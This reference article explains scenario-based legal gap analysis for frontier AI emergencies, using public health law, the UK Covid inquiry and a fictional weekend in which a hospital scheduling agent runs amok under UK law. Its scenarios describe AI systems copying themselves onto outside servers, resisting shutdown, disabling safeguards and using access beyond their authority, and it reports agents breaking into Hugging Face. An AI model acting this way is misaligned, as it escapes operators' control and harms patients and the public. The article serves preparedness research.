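# Scenario-based legal gap analysis as a tool for frontier AI readiness

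## What the method is and where it came from

Scenario-based legal gap analysis is a method for finding out, before an emergency, whether the law would let officials deal with it. An analyst writes out a concrete sequence of events and, at each point where someone in government would have to act, looks for a law that allows that person to do so in the time available. If there is no such law, or it would be no use in practice, the analyst records a legal gap. Public health lawyers in the United States have done this kind of work on epidemics and bioterrorism since the early 2000s. Since 2024, think tanks have been trying it on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

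*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an unreleased frontier model that copies itself out of its developer's systems and onto rented cloud computers. If that happened today, who would detect it, which agency would be responsible for responding, whom should the agency consult, and what legal powers would it need to stop the model? Planners call this kind of emergency loss of control, meaning that an AI system acts outside its operators' authority in a way they cannot readily stop. Legal gap analysis is mainly about the last question, but it must also consider the others, because officials cannot use their powers to respond to an emergency they have not noticed.

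### Powers, duties and triggers

A legal power is authority that the law gives a named official or body to do something or to order others to do it. Crown Law's *Q1*, a guide for officials in New Zealand, explains that such powers usually come from statutes or regulations, though a few remain in judge-made law and the Crown's old prerogatives. An official whose statute lacks the necessary power may find another source, but only within limits.

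A duty requires an official to act, whereas a power only permits it. According to *Floods*, a British environment minister's written answer to a parliamentary question (Hardy, 2025), local highway authorities have a duty to maintain their roads under the Highways Act 1980 and a power to close them temporarily under the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984. Companies can have duties too. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws requiring AI developers to report serious incidents. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI emergencies, says that "reporting is not response", because a developer's duty to report gives the official who receives the report no power to act on it.

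A trigger is the condition that must hold before a power is available or a duty applies. It may be a fact, an official's judgment about the facts, or a formal declaration.

Three kinds of power come up constantly in this work. An information power lets officials compel a company to hand over facts, records or access. A direction power lets them order the company to act or to stop. An emergency power is triggered by an emergency, often a declared one, and may let officials demand information, give orders or set aside ordinary rules. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), which concerns AI and national security, includes both an authority to obtain information about an incident's cause and a separate role for government in coordinating emergency containment. An agency with only an information power could learn a great deal about an escaped model but would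 have no authority to shut it down, and an agency with only a direction power might not know what to order.

### A flooded bridge

Suppose that on a winter night a river in England rises over a small road bridge. Who may close it?

Under section 14 of the 1984 Act, the traffic authority may close a road if it thinks a restriction is necessary because of likely danger to the public or serious damage to the road. It can make an order or, if the closure must start "without delay", issue a notice. North East Lincolnshire Council's *The Legislative Position In Respect To Road Closure* (2016) adds that the traffic authority is the local council, and that only the council and the police can close a road, even in an emergency. It also says that parish councils and residents have no power to block flooded roads but are likely to do so anyway, with cars and wheelie bins. The Environment Agency advises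 the council on water levels, but the council decides whether to close the road, according to Hardy.

So far, a list of road statutes would have produced the same answer, but the next events in the scenario raise further problems. The sensible diversion runs along a road that belongs to the neighbouring council. The first council can restrict traffic there only with the neighbour's consent, and only by an order, because it cannot use the quick notice on another authority's road. The neighbouring council could act itself if someone there can be reached that night. There is also a farmhouse on the far bank that people can reach on foot only by the bridge. Section 14 forbids any order or notice that would at any time cut off pedestrian access to such a house. The council may therefore stop the cars, but under this section it may not stop the farmer from walking onto a bridge that is about to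 collapse. It would have to find another power or call the police.

Further down the street, passing vans are pushing standing water into people's front rooms. An MP had asked the government about closing roads to prevent this, and Hardy's answer repeated the two grounds in the Act, which are danger to the public and serious damage to the highway. Neither ground mentions damage to houses, and council lawyers might disagree about whether a flooded living room is a danger to the public.

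### Seven kinds of gap

Scenario-based legal gap analysis reveals several kinds of problems, which need different fixes. The list below is a working classification made for this reference, not a standard one.

1. No power exists. Nobody in government has authority to take the step.
2. The trigger is not met. There is a power, but its condition has not come about, as with the street where the water threatens houses and neither the public nor the road.
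3. The wrong body holds the power. The residents at the bridge can see the water, and only the council or the police can close the road.
4. The target is out of reach. The company or the machine that officials need to control is in another country, or otherwise beyond their authority.
5. The power is too slow. Consultation, a court hearing or the drafting of an order takes longer than the emergency allows. The notice procedure in section 14 exists to avoid this.
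6. Officials lack the information to use the power. According to The Future Society, no US agency can verify where the most powerful AI chips are or what is running on them. An order to switch a computer off needs an address.
7. The scope of the power is contested. In New South Wales the state emergency service may direct a person not to enter an emergency area. Does that allow it to close a flooded road? Correspondents of a legal blog thought so, as Australian Emergency Law's *NSW SES directing a person not to enter an emergency area* (2016) reports, but the section speaks of people and premises and does not mention closing roads.

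Actual cases tend to fit more than one category on the list. *The National Action Agenda for Public Health Legal Preparedness* (2008), a journal supplement, describes one from Maryland. In early 2001 a Baltimore journalist reported that young women had developed severe conjunctivitis, possibly from cosmetic contact lenses that beauty salons were selling illegally, without prescriptions. The governor wanted immediate action, but the federal Food and Drug Administration lacked enforcement authority and the state's Board of Optometry had no authority to intervene. The state health department had only broad protective powers, and it was unclear whether they covered lenses. It went ahead with cease and desist orders, court injunctions and public warnings, and sales fell but did not stop. In 2003 the legislature gave the department an express power to prohibit such sales. The case involved a missing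 power, a power in the wrong hands and a power of doubtful scope, so an analyst who had worked through it in 2000 would have had to say which body's problem to fix.

Two further difficulties fit the seven kinds less well. One is a law that forbids the necessary step. Fidler, Kamoie and colleagues (2008) point out in *Assessing Laws and Legal Authorities for Public Health Emergency Legal Preparedness* that licensing, staffing and other rules may stop a hospital from taking in extra patients during a pandemic. Officials may be able to waive the rules, but a patient who comes to harm can still cite the waived standard as evidence of negligence. In such cases the analyst looks for a power to suspend the law, which can be missing or slow like any other power.

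The other difficulty is money, which can limit a power in ways that the statute granting it does not show. US law gives the health secretary seemingly almost unlimited authority to take "such action as may be appropriate" after determining that there is a public health emergency. But Eric Hargan, then acting deputy secretary of the department, explained in *The National Action Agenda* that the secretary largely could not use funds already set aside for other purposes. The emergency fund meant for such occasions was "a dry hole", because Congress had never put anything in it.

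### Starting from the scenario or from the statute book

The opposite procedure is a statute-first inventory, in which analysts list the laws in force and then ask what each could do in an emergency. Public health lawyers draw much the same distinction. The Global Health Security Agenda's *An Approach to Defining Legal Preparedness* (2023) separates "legal mapping" from "legal assessment". Mapping records what authorities exist and what they do and do not provide, and deliberately excludes evaluation. Assessment judges how well the laws work and looks for gaps, and may include simulation exercises. The two distinctions do not match exactly, since a lawyer can assess a statute without a scenario.

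An inventory is good at finding broad old powers whose titles don't suggest they might be useful, and it does not depend on anyone having guessed the right emergency. But an entry such as "councils may close roads quickly" can be true and still omit the awkward clause that affects the farmhouse. Anyone can read that clause in the statute, but a reader has little reason to stop at it until the story puts a farmer on the far bank. Inventories also handle sequence badly. They can show that two agencies each have a good power but miss that nobody is responsible for the hour in between, so a long list of statutes can be mistaken for readiness.

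Working from a scenario shows timing and handovers, and it forces the analyst to say who does what. However, it misses emergencies that no scenario covers. Mengesha and colleagues warn that adding scenarios without a declared method of selection risks bias, and any bias in the selection will carry over into the list of gaps. A less obvious weakness is that an analyst looking for one particular power may search the obvious statutes, find nothing, and report a gap that an obscure provision already fills. The two procedures therefore work better together. The Global Health Security Agenda treats mapping and assessment as parts of a single process, along with "legal surveillance", the tracking of changes in the law.

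### Why frontier AI strains older law

Private companies build and run frontier AI models, whereas a bridge is a single, fixed structure that a public authority looks after. Officials therefore depend on the companies' cooperation, or on a legal power to direct them, for almost anything they want to do. In pilot ratings by Mengesha and colleagues, government capabilities looked less available where they touched new private infrastructure such as the AI industry's own, but this is an informed guess because the team rated only 13 of its 65 capabilities, each at most twice. The computers may also be abroad, and the same paper notes that cutting off computing power is easier for the country where the computers are. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which a model makes its developer's research ten times faster, which leaves little room for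 procedures that take weeks. A model can also be copied, because its weights, the numbers that training produces and that a computer needs to run it, are a file. If someone steals that file, an order to the original developer won't stop the stolen copy from running, and Wasil and colleagues warn that a leak or theft could significantly undermine the government's ability to respond.

### From public health to AI

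Modern American work on public health law grew out of the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed. Fidler, Kamoie and colleagues describe a burst of lawmaking from then until Hurricane Katrina in 2005, as legislators created new authorities, updated old ones and reorganized federal agencies. The Model State Emergency Health Powers Act, a template statute for the states, dates from December 2001. From 2002, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) made legal preparedness an explicit part of its grants to states.

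*HHS/CDC Legal Response to SARS Outbreak* reports that before the 2003 SARS outbreak, health agencies had used their lawyers as "technicians" who interpreted arcane statutes on request, and that the lawyers had no quick way to reach one another. During the outbreak, CDC set up conference calls so that federal, state and local counsel could compare notes.

In June 2007 CDC and its partners brought 242 officials, lawyers, judges and others to Atlanta for the first National Summit on Public Health Legal Preparedness, recorded in *The National Action Agenda*. The summit took its definition of legal preparedness from a 2003 article: a public health system's attainment of "specified legal benchmarks or standards essential to the preparedness of that system". This definition is rather empty because it depends on benchmarks it does not supply. The paper setting out the framework acknowledged that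 putting the summit's proposals into effect would have to give those benchmarks practical content. The four elements that came with the definition have been more useful: the laws themselves, officials' competence in using them, coordination across jurisdictions and sectors, and information about the law and good practice.

Cases in the same volume show why the laws alone are not enough. In 1998 a California county jailed a tuberculosis patient for about ten months after she had failed to follow her treatment. State law had prohibited using jails this way since 1997, and the county paid a $1.2 million settlement. Montana handled a comparable case in 2006 without jailing the patient, a student with drug-resistant tuberculosis. One county restricted her travel, the county with the airport barred her from flying, and officials notified the airline. She complied. The difference was whether officials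 knew what their law allowed. Coordination failed in 1997, when a toxic organism was killing fish around Chesapeake Bay. Maryland closed its affected rivers, Virginia left its waters open, and the public did not know what to believe.

These experiences made the summit's participants wary of simply looking for missing statutes. Fidler, Pestronk and colleagues (2008), in *Improving Laws and Legal Authorities for Public Health Emergency Legal Preparedness*, report that participants put learning the existing law ahead of passing new law, partly because some health officials were uncomfortable using powers they knew they had. Participants also suggested regular exercises to find out where legal powers were insufficient, the sort of work that states took up in the Social Distancing Law Project.

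A July 2024 paper by Wasil and colleagues is an early application of the method to AI. Its five steps are to name a threat, describe a plausible scenario, ask how the federal government would detect it, ask how the government would prevent or respond to it, and list the gaps. The paper applies these steps to a loss of control, a foreign theft of model weights, and the use of a public model to make biological weapons. In the loss-of-control scenario, company employees are worried about the national security implications but do not know whom in government to contact. This is a gap of the sixth kind, and the paper's remedies for it include a hotline and regular government interviews with developers' staff. Much of the analysis concerns expertise and organisation, and legal authority is one part of it.

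Other proposals followed in 2025. In July the research organisation RAND published *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), which covers emergency planning for that one class of event. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, gave law a more central place in its September report. According to *Preparing for AI emergencies*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, the centre wants the government to secure access to information about threats from frontier AI and to have strong legal powers to direct a fast response. In Australia, analysts have stress-tested existing legislation.

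Mengesha and colleagues criticize earlier AI studies for each examining only one class of threat in depth, although Wasil and colleagues covered three. The framework Mengesha and colleagues propose is much broader, with 28 scenarios, but it describes what any competent government would need to be able to do. They leave it to a separate audit of each country to determine whether its government has the legal power to do those things.

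## Choosing the scenarios

If the flooded bridge had led only to an empty field, the analyst would have reported that the council could close it and missed the clause about pedestrian access. A scenario tests only the powers its events call for, so whoever chooses the scenarios also decides, usually without meaning to, which gaps the analysis can find. The resulting distortion of the findings is called scenario selection bias.

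### Planning for influenza

In 2019 many people, in the UK and abroad, believed that the UK was among the countries best prepared for a pandemic. *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (Hallett, 2024), the "Module 1" report of the official Covid-19 inquiry, concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

The government's risk assessments grouped similar risks together and represented each group by a single "reasonable worst case scenario". Infectious disease had two such scenarios. In the 2019 edition, an influenza pandemic made half the population ill and killed 820,000 people, while an outbreak of some other new disease caused 2,000 casualties and 200 deaths. The second scenario was based on data from the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2003, which killed 774 people worldwide and nobody in the UK. The assessment had no scenario for a new, non-influenza disease that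 spread as widely as influenza.

The two scenarios were also based on opposite assumptions about the response. The influenza figures excluded the effect of countermeasures, and the government's 2011 strategy assumed that stopping a new virus would almost certainly be impossible. For the smaller outbreak, planners assumed that basic contact tracing would be enough. Because planners treated controlling the spread of disease as futile in one scenario and easy in the other, they had no reason to prepare controls for a whole population. According to Hallett, the scenarios left out large-scale border screening, quarantine and contact tracing, just as they left out Covid-19 itself. They also left out lockdown, which the epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse described to the inquiry as "an ad hoc public health intervention contrived in real time".

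Each of these measures raises legal questions. May ministers order healthy people to stay at home, and for how long before Parliament has to agree? Can an official make someone name their contacts, or make those contacts isolate? Who may hold travellers at the border, and where? The law may already have answered some of these, but a lawyer working from the influenza scenario would have had little reason to check. The 2011 strategy presumed voluntary compliance and kept legal coercion as a last resort. A lawyer could have confirmed that every step in that plan was lawful without learning whether ministers had the powers they wanted in March 2020.

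Some experts dispute that the choice of disease was the main mistake. Thomas House, a statistician at the University of Manchester, told the Science Media Centre that the claim "we prepared for flu not COVID" made little sense to him. Another expert there judged the plans unfit "as much for flu as for other viruses", because the planners had not considered holding back a wave of infection until vaccines were ready. Matt Hancock, the health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, similarly told the inquiry that the doctrine of coping with a pandemic instead of preventing it was a bigger error than the focus on influenza. He had an interest in blaming a doctrine he had inherited, although he had also been responsible for it since July 2018. But the argument is good, because planners would have faced most of the questions about lockdown if they had planned to suppress a severe influenza pandemic, and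 few of them if they had planned for a coronavirus they thought unstoppable. A scenario's assumptions about what officials could achieve therefore matter at least as much as the event it describes.

### The scenarios in AI studies

Studies of AI emergencies have chosen scenarios in several ways. Wasil and colleagues picked threats they found plausible, and Somani and colleagues considered only loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collected twelve loss-of-control scenarios from published work and placed them on axes of severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

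*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), a taxonomy from the Transformative Futures Institute, builds scenarios by combining features in a pair of two-by-two grids. One grid covers adversarial events, in which an AI system works against human control, and crosses the system's capability with how deeply it has become entrenched in infrastructure. The other covers accidental events, in which control is lost through dependence on AI or interactions between systems, and crosses speed with entrenchment.

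| Study | Scenarios | How chosen | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Three US emergencies in detail, five more in brief | For plausibility, as illustrations | Slow harms, near misses, accidents that begin at a foreign developer |
| Somani and colleagues | Loss of control only | By definition: human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI | Deliberate misuse by people |
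| Stix and colleagues | Twelve loss-of-control events | From a literature review, with economic impact standing in for severity and persistence | Human disempowerment, estimates of likelihood, events nobody had written about |
| Gruetzemacher | Eight types in two grids | By combining features of catastrophic events | Detection, verification, geopolitics, most lesser events |

The method of choosing scenarios can determine whether an analysis covers slow harms. Stix and colleagues set human disempowerment aside because it is so uncertain, but Gruetzemacher's grid includes it in one corner as "slow capture", in which critical sectors come to depend on AI over some years while human skills and oversight decline. An analyst using that scenario would have to ask which regulator could act when no particular day looks like an emergency. The taxonomy does not address that question. Its remedy for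 accidental events is the circuit breaker, an automatic cut-off like the halt in stock trading during a crash, and it is hard to see what would trigger one during a decline that takes years.

Using economic impact for both of Apollo's axes has a drawback too. A rogue program that does little damage but is nearly impossible to remove would be difficult to place. Such a program is interesting to a lawyer because the harm might never be great enough to trigger an emergency power, while ordinary powers kept failing to remove it.

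Some of these studies also contain assumptions like the one in the British influenza plan. In their scenarios about stolen weights and about a public model that helps people make biological weapons, Wasil and colleagues concentrate on prevention because nobody can "unrelease" a model's weights. Gruetzemacher distinguishes catastrophes where regaining control is "extremely costly" from those where it is "impossible". He sees no need for a response plan for the second kind, though he wants investment to make them less hopeless. Both positions are reasonable as engineering, but a legal analysis that adopts them leaves out questions such as whether an official could order cloud companies to stop running a stolen model, or websites to stop distributing a dangerous one. Such orders might reduce the harm even if some copies survived.

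### The case for being concrete

Despite these difficulties, the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues for using particular scenarios rather than reasoning about AI emergencies in general. The project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast in the form of a story, argues that many policy proposals prove unworkable when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they help.

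One of its examples is a law that makes AI developers liable for the harm they cause. In the story, a US company is using a powerful model to speed up its research and does not know whether it can trust the model. A Chinese competitor is two months behind. The company may lose control of the model if it carries on, but stopping would mean giving up its lead. The threat of a lawsuit does not seem to affect what happens next. The project concedes that liability might have prevented some risky releases earlier, or might matter more if the main danger were malicious use. It argues that working through the story forces people to say which danger they have in mind.

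Another example comes from the project's own drafting. Its writers wanted the United States and China to agree in the story to pause development, but realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology for checking compliance, much of which did not exist. They therefore added an earlier scene with a crash programme to develop it.

The essay is about policies, but much of it also applies to statutes. An order to halt a training run, for example, may depend on an inspection that another agency had to begin weeks before. Asking "what happens next?" is a good way to notice that nobody had the power to begin that inspection. The project supports its argument with a handful of examples it devised itself, and it has not compared analysts who used scenarios with analysts who did not.

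The AI Futures Project also lists four costs:

- Readers cannot tell which details the writer is confident about, or which ones matter, and may end up arguing about trivia.
- A story takes longer to read than a list of principles.
- Writing one can make its author more confident while leaving confusions in place.
- The author may become anchored to one future, when even a best guess may be unlikely.

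The first of these is awkward for lawyers, because a seemingly trivial fact, such as who owns a data centre, can decide whether a legal power applies. Analysts could help by marking the facts that affect the legal answer and telling readers not to worry about the rest.

### Where selection goes wrong

Planners are easily drawn to recent and vivid events. British planners had good reason to include SARS in their risk assessment, but they mistakenly used that one outbreak to set the scale for every new disease other than influenza. AI planners could easily make the same mistake. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, an analyst would naturally write a scenario about agents escaping from a test, and might then treat it as the standard form of loss of control.

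Writing a scenario can have a similar effect on its author. The AI Futures Project cites the simulation heuristic, the psychological finding that people judge easily imagined events to be more likely. Someone who has spent a month on one elaborate scenario will probably overestimate its likelihood compared with scenarios nobody wrote. In a gap analysis, a gap in the most polished scenario could therefore look more urgent than one in a rough sketch, even though polish is not evidence of likelihood or importance.

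A sponsor's interests can shape the list of scenarios without anyone interfering. George Osborne, a former chancellor, told the UK inquiry that the Treasury planned only for financial or economic emergencies in which it was the lead department. It had no plan for the economic consequences of a pandemic response, although Hallett cites an estimate that government spending because of Covid-19 would exceed £376 billion. Much of the AI work addresses national security officials, including CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, which came from an exercise the Canadian think tank ran with the country's Privy Council Office. That audience may give less attention to harms that consumer or labour regulators would handle. This is a reason to ask who commissioned a set of scenarios, but it is not evidence that any sponsor had an inconvenient one removed.

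The audience is also part of the reason scenarios tend to be extreme. RAND's Day After AGI exercises simulate a meeting of the US government's most senior national security officials, who don't meet about minor incidents, so every scenario is an acute crisis for national or economic security. But extreme scenarios are a poor test of legal triggers, because few lawyers will dispute that there is an emergency when thousands of people are dead. Whether there is an emergency tends to be harder to decide days earlier, when an official has a worrying report but no proof of harm.

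Planning for the worst also doesn't ensure that a plan covers lesser events. The influenza scenario had more than three times the roughly 225,000 deaths that official UK figures attributed to Covid-19 by June 2023. Hallett notes that a 2010 review had already recorded unease that people might read a reasonable worst case as a prediction.

Filtering by probability can exclude scenarios on the basis of unreliable estimates. According to Hallett, the 2019 British assessment left out any risk with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year or two. The Royal Academy of Engineering later advised the government not to use likelihood as the main basis for setting priorities, because it is hard to assess with confidence. The likelihood of AI emergencies is even harder to assess, because they have a much shorter record than epidemics.

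### How many scenarios are enough?

A simple calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose that a legal gap shows up in 10% of all possible scenarios, and that an analyst draws scenarios independently and at random. Each draw misses the gap with probability 0.9, so the chance that *n* draws find it is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

If a gap shows up in 10% of scenarios, an analyst who draws five at random, the number of threats in the Australian stress test, has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of finding it. Reaching a 90% chance takes 22 draws. If the gap shows up in only 2% of scenarios, the chance with five draws is about 10%, and reaching 90% takes 114.

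These figures assume that at least one scenario in the pool would expose the gap. If the gap arises only when control erodes slowly, and the analyst draws only from sudden crises, the chance of finding it is zero on every draw. Adding more sudden crises will make the study longer and perhaps more convincing, but it won't expose the gap.

Real sets of scenarios are not independent either. Wasil and colleagues' theft scenario reuses four background assumptions from their loss-of-control scenario: the AI system's capabilities, the developer's character, public attitudes and the government's awareness of the threat. Neither scenario would reveal a gap that appears only when one of those assumptions is different. In the extreme case, five legally identical scenarios have the same 10% chance of revealing the gap as one scenario.

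The calculation also optimistically assumes that the analyst will recognise the gap when a scenario exposes it. The 10% is an assumption that no one could measure, because nobody has a list of all possible AI emergencies. The calculation therefore shows that a handful of scenarios is a weak search, but not that 22 is a strong one.

### Better ways to choose

Deliberately varying the scenarios can find more gaps than choosing them at random. Suppose there are ten legally distinct kinds of event, all equally common, and a gap arises in just one. Ten random draws will include that kind 65% of the time, whereas one scenario of each kind will always include it. The kinds can be hard to identify, but the law is a useful guide because whether a power applies often depends on a fairly small number of facts.

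The analyst can therefore start from one scenario and change those facts one at a time. In the scenario of the unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers, the cloud company could be foreign, the developer could refuse to help, a thief could have made the copy, or someone could already have been hurt. The developer could also have published the weights before the incident, or the copying could take months instead of a single night. If a change leads to a different legal answer, the analyst has found a fact that the answer depends on. Each version takes little extra work because most of the story stays the same.

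With six such facts, each having two possible values, this takes seven scenarios including the original, compared with 64 for every combination. But changing one fact at a time misses gaps that appear only when two facts change together. An uncooperative developer may not matter if officials can go to a domestic cloud company, and a foreign cloud company may not matter if the developer can shut off the model. Together, they could leave officials with nobody to give an order to. Testing every pair of changes adds 15 scenarios, for a total of 22.

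Hallett recommends something similar for pandemics. Planners would vary the disease's characteristics, with fatality rates from perhaps 0.01% to 10% and beyond, and work out the effects and possible interventions for each version. Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's civil contingencies secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the inquiry that using multiple pandemic scenarios would have taken too many resources and that the secretariat "did not realistically have the capacity". This is a serious objection to preparing 22 full risk assessments, but it has less force against short legal variations. The AI Futures Project considers even a one-page scenario better than none.

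Some scenarios should fall just below a statutory threshold. Wasil and colleagues, for example, found a gap in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which was in force when they wrote. Developers had to report the results of safety tests, but if staff noticed a dangerous capability during development, outside any formal test, the company would not have had to tell the government. A scenario that began with a failed safety test would not have revealed this gap.

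Definitions of loss of control can hide near misses in the same way. Stix and colleagues quote a US Senate bill that counts an AI system as out of control if, among other things, it "alters operational rules or safety constraints without authorization". Another definition they quote, from an international statement of research priorities, requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". A system that switches off one of its safeguards, which staff restore within the hour, meets the first definition but not the second. An analyst who used the stricter definition to choose scenarios would never test how the bill handled such an event. A scenario based on Gruetzemacher's mildest adversarial type, a "nuisance rogue" that resists shutdown but is not seriously hard to contain, would be useful here.

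Legislatures often set thresholds high to keep governments from interfering too readily, so an event below the threshold does not prove a gap. The analyst still has to explain why officials would need to act sooner. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. There may therefore be no agreed threshold to test, in which case the analyst would have to run the scenario at several levels of severity.

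Letting critics choose some of the scenarios is a further safeguard. Hallett found that "groupthink" had often undermined the advice to ministers, and recommended that governments regularly use "red teams", outsiders who challenge the evidence and policies behind emergency planning. It would be a small step to have them challenge the list of scenarios too. A civil liberties lawyer might propose a false alarm, in which ministers shut down a company's computers and then learn that there was no danger. That scenario would test whether a power is too easy to use, a question that an analyst searching for missing powers is unlikely to ask. The critics should choose their scenarios before anyone works out how the law applies, and the published study should list the scenarios that were rejected.

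Critics from the same field may share its blind spots, though. Before Covid-19, experts across the Western world advised that influenza was the greatest large-scale threat to health, and Osborne told the inquiry that nobody had thought lockdowns possible until China imposed one in 2020. A panel of outsiders in 2015 might well have chosen influenza too. But if planners had changed the existing scenario's assumption that nothing could hold back the virus, they could have asked what legal powers a lockdown would need, even with the wrong disease.

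## Tracing a scenario through the statutes, with a British example

Once analysts have chosen a scenario, they can start looking up the law. The work has four steps.

1. Write a timeline that gives each event a time, and note separately when officials would learn of it. Software may fail at six in the morning without anyone in government hearing about it until ten.
2. Mark each point where the state must learn something, decide something or order something.
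3. For each of these points, find the relevant law and record seven things: the statute and section, the trigger, the office holder who may act, the reach (which people and places the power covers), the speed (how long it takes to produce a binding order), the safeguards, and the remedy if someone disobeys.
4. Classify any gap, for example with the seven kinds listed earlier.

Analysts should count only law in force on the date of the scenario. This excludes bills, because officials cannot use them yet. It also helps to check ordinary law before emergency law, because an emergency power may be available only when ordinary powers are too slow or too weak.

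Some points on the timeline need no legal power. A hospital may switch off its own software, and a company may hand over its records when asked. The analyst should write these down too, or the table will show gaps where voluntary action could be enough.

### A fictional weekend

The following example is fictional. At 6 a.m. on Saturday 5 December 2026, an AI agent that schedules tests and beds for fourteen hospitals in London and the North West begins cancelling blood tests and locking staff out of patient records. The agent comes from a British software firm but runs on a US developer's model, which the developer hosts partly in America and partly in a rented data centre in Berkshire. The hospitals disconnect the agent, but it has already opened accounts with their suppliers and is using those accounts to cancel deliveries. Nobody knows whether the cause is a fault, a hijacking or a loss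 of control. The health department first hears of the problem at 10 a.m.

Officials need four things:

- by hour 6, the developer's logs, to see what the agent has been doing and where else it is running
- by hour 12, an end to the agent's access to the model
- by hour 24, the isolation of the Berkshire data centre, where copies of the agent are still active
- by hour 48, powers that will keep the restrictions in place during an investigation lasting several months

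The developer's lawyers want a binding order before the company acts, because other customers depend on the same service. If the company cooperated without an order, officials might not need a legal power for the first two steps.

### The ordinary law

Britain's main network security law is the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018. It requires operators of essential services, including hospitals, to secure their systems and report serious incidents to a regulator within 72 hours. It also covers three kinds of digital service: online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing. Regulators can demand information from covered organisations and order them to fix security failures.

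A company that offers an AI model over the internet doesn't obviously belong on that list. The government's lawyers might argue that it provides cloud computing, since its customers are in effect using a share of its computers, but the company's lawyers would probably disagree. In March 2026 an MP asked whether the incident reporting rules in a new cyber security bill would cover new kinds of failure in AI systems. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, answered that providers of essential services would report more forms of harmful incident to their regulators (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In this example those providers are the hospitals, which know the least about what the model is doing.

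### Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act

If the ordinary law is inadequate, ministers can consider making emergency regulations under Part 2 of the UK's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*. Section 19 defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or as war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. A threat to human welfare counts only if the event involves, causes or may cause one of eight listed harms, which include loss of life, illness, and disruption of health services or communication systems. The event may occur outside the United Kingdom. The loss of blood tests at fourteen hospitals would very probably qualify as an emergency.

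Section 1 of the Act, which governs local planning, contains a second definition that is easy to confuse with this one. It refers to damage "in a place in the United Kingdom", whereas section 19 refers to the United Kingdom, one of its four parts, or a region. The difference suggests that Part 2 is meant for larger events, so trouble at one small hospital might be an emergency for the local council's planners but not for a minister.

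Section 21 sets three conditions. An emergency must have occurred, be occurring or be about to occur; it must be necessary to make provision to prevent, control or mitigate some aspect or effect of it; and the need must be urgent. Under the section, new provision can be necessary if existing law might not be effective enough, or if checking whether officials can rely on it would risk serious delay. So if lawyers can't quickly settle whether an AI developer provides cloud computing, the minister need not wait for an answer, because the uncertainty is itself a reason to use Part 2.

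Under section 20 the King makes the regulations by Order in Council. If arranging an Order would cause serious delay, a senior minister (the Prime Minister, a Secretary of State or a Commissioner of the Treasury) may make them alone. Whoever makes the regulations must first state what the emergency is and declare that the conditions are met and that the regulations are appropriate, proportionate and compatible with human rights.

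Section 22 allows the regulations to do anything an Act of Parliament could do, if the person making them is satisfied that it is appropriate for dealing with the emergency. Its list of examples includes giving orders, prohibiting activities, confiscating property and setting aside other laws. Section 23 rules out compulsory military service, bans on strikes, and changes to the Human Rights Act or to Part 2 itself. The regulations may create new offences only for disobedience or obstruction, with a maximum penalty of three months in prison or a magistrates' court fine.

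### Working through the four deadlines

By noon on Saturday, officials want the logs. They can question the hospitals under the 2018 Regulations, but perhaps not the developer. If someone hijacked the agent, the police could ask a judge for an order under the Crime (Overseas Production Orders) Act 2019, which covers electronic data held abroad, but the company would normally have seven days to comply. If the agent merely malfunctioned, there may be no crime to investigate.

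Emergency regulations could require companies to hand over records. Section 22 doesn't mention information, but it only lists examples. It is less clear whether the regulations could bind a company in California. Parliament can pass laws about conduct abroad, and the regulations may do whatever an Act could do. But section 23 requires them to specify the parts or regions of the United Kingdom where they have effect, and the examples in section 22 extend only as far as the continental shelf. Even if the regulations did apply, a fine from a magistrates' court would be unlikely to worry a large US developer. An order to a British subsidiary would be more useful if staff there could retrieve the logs.

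The minister also has only two hours to decide that there is an emergency, get legal advice, and have the regulations drafted, because the health department heard at 10 a.m. Under section 24, the regulations must require the appointment of a coordinator for each region they cover. No minister has ever done any of this under Part 2, so there is no record of how long it takes. A department that had already prepared a draft might meet the deadline, but one without a draft would probably miss it.

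At hour 12 the aim is to cut off the agent's access to the model. A regulator can make an order under the 2018 Regulations only if a covered organisation has failed in its security duties, and nobody has yet established whether one has. Emergency regulations would be a better fit. If the order can't reach the developer, ministers can forbid the British software firm and the hospitals' suppliers from using the service. This would work less well than an order to the developer, because officials would have to find all the accounts the agent has opened, and those accounts are listed in the logs they couldn't get at noon.

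The minister has to draft the regulations only once. Section 22 lets the regulations give a named person the power to issue directions, in writing or orally, so later directions could take minutes. The minister therefore needs to anticipate at the drafting stage what officials will want on Sunday as well as on Saturday.

The data centre is the easiest target legally. It is in England, so the police or engineers can go there if its operator refuses to cooperate. But a lawyer who named only the regions with disrupted hospitals, London and the North West, would have left it out, because it is in Berkshire, in the South East. The minister must also be satisfied that the effect is proportionate, which is difficult without knowing who else uses the building. If another hospital or a bank keeps its systems there, isolating the whole building could do more harm than the agent.

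By Monday morning, officials want longer-lasting powers. Under section 26, emergency regulations last at most 30 days, so regulations made on Saturday would expire at the end of 3 January 2027. Section 27 requires the minister to lay them before Parliament as soon as is reasonably practicable. They then lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them. If the minister laid them on Monday, the Houses would have until the end of Sunday 13 December to approve them. The Houses may also amend or cancel the regulations.

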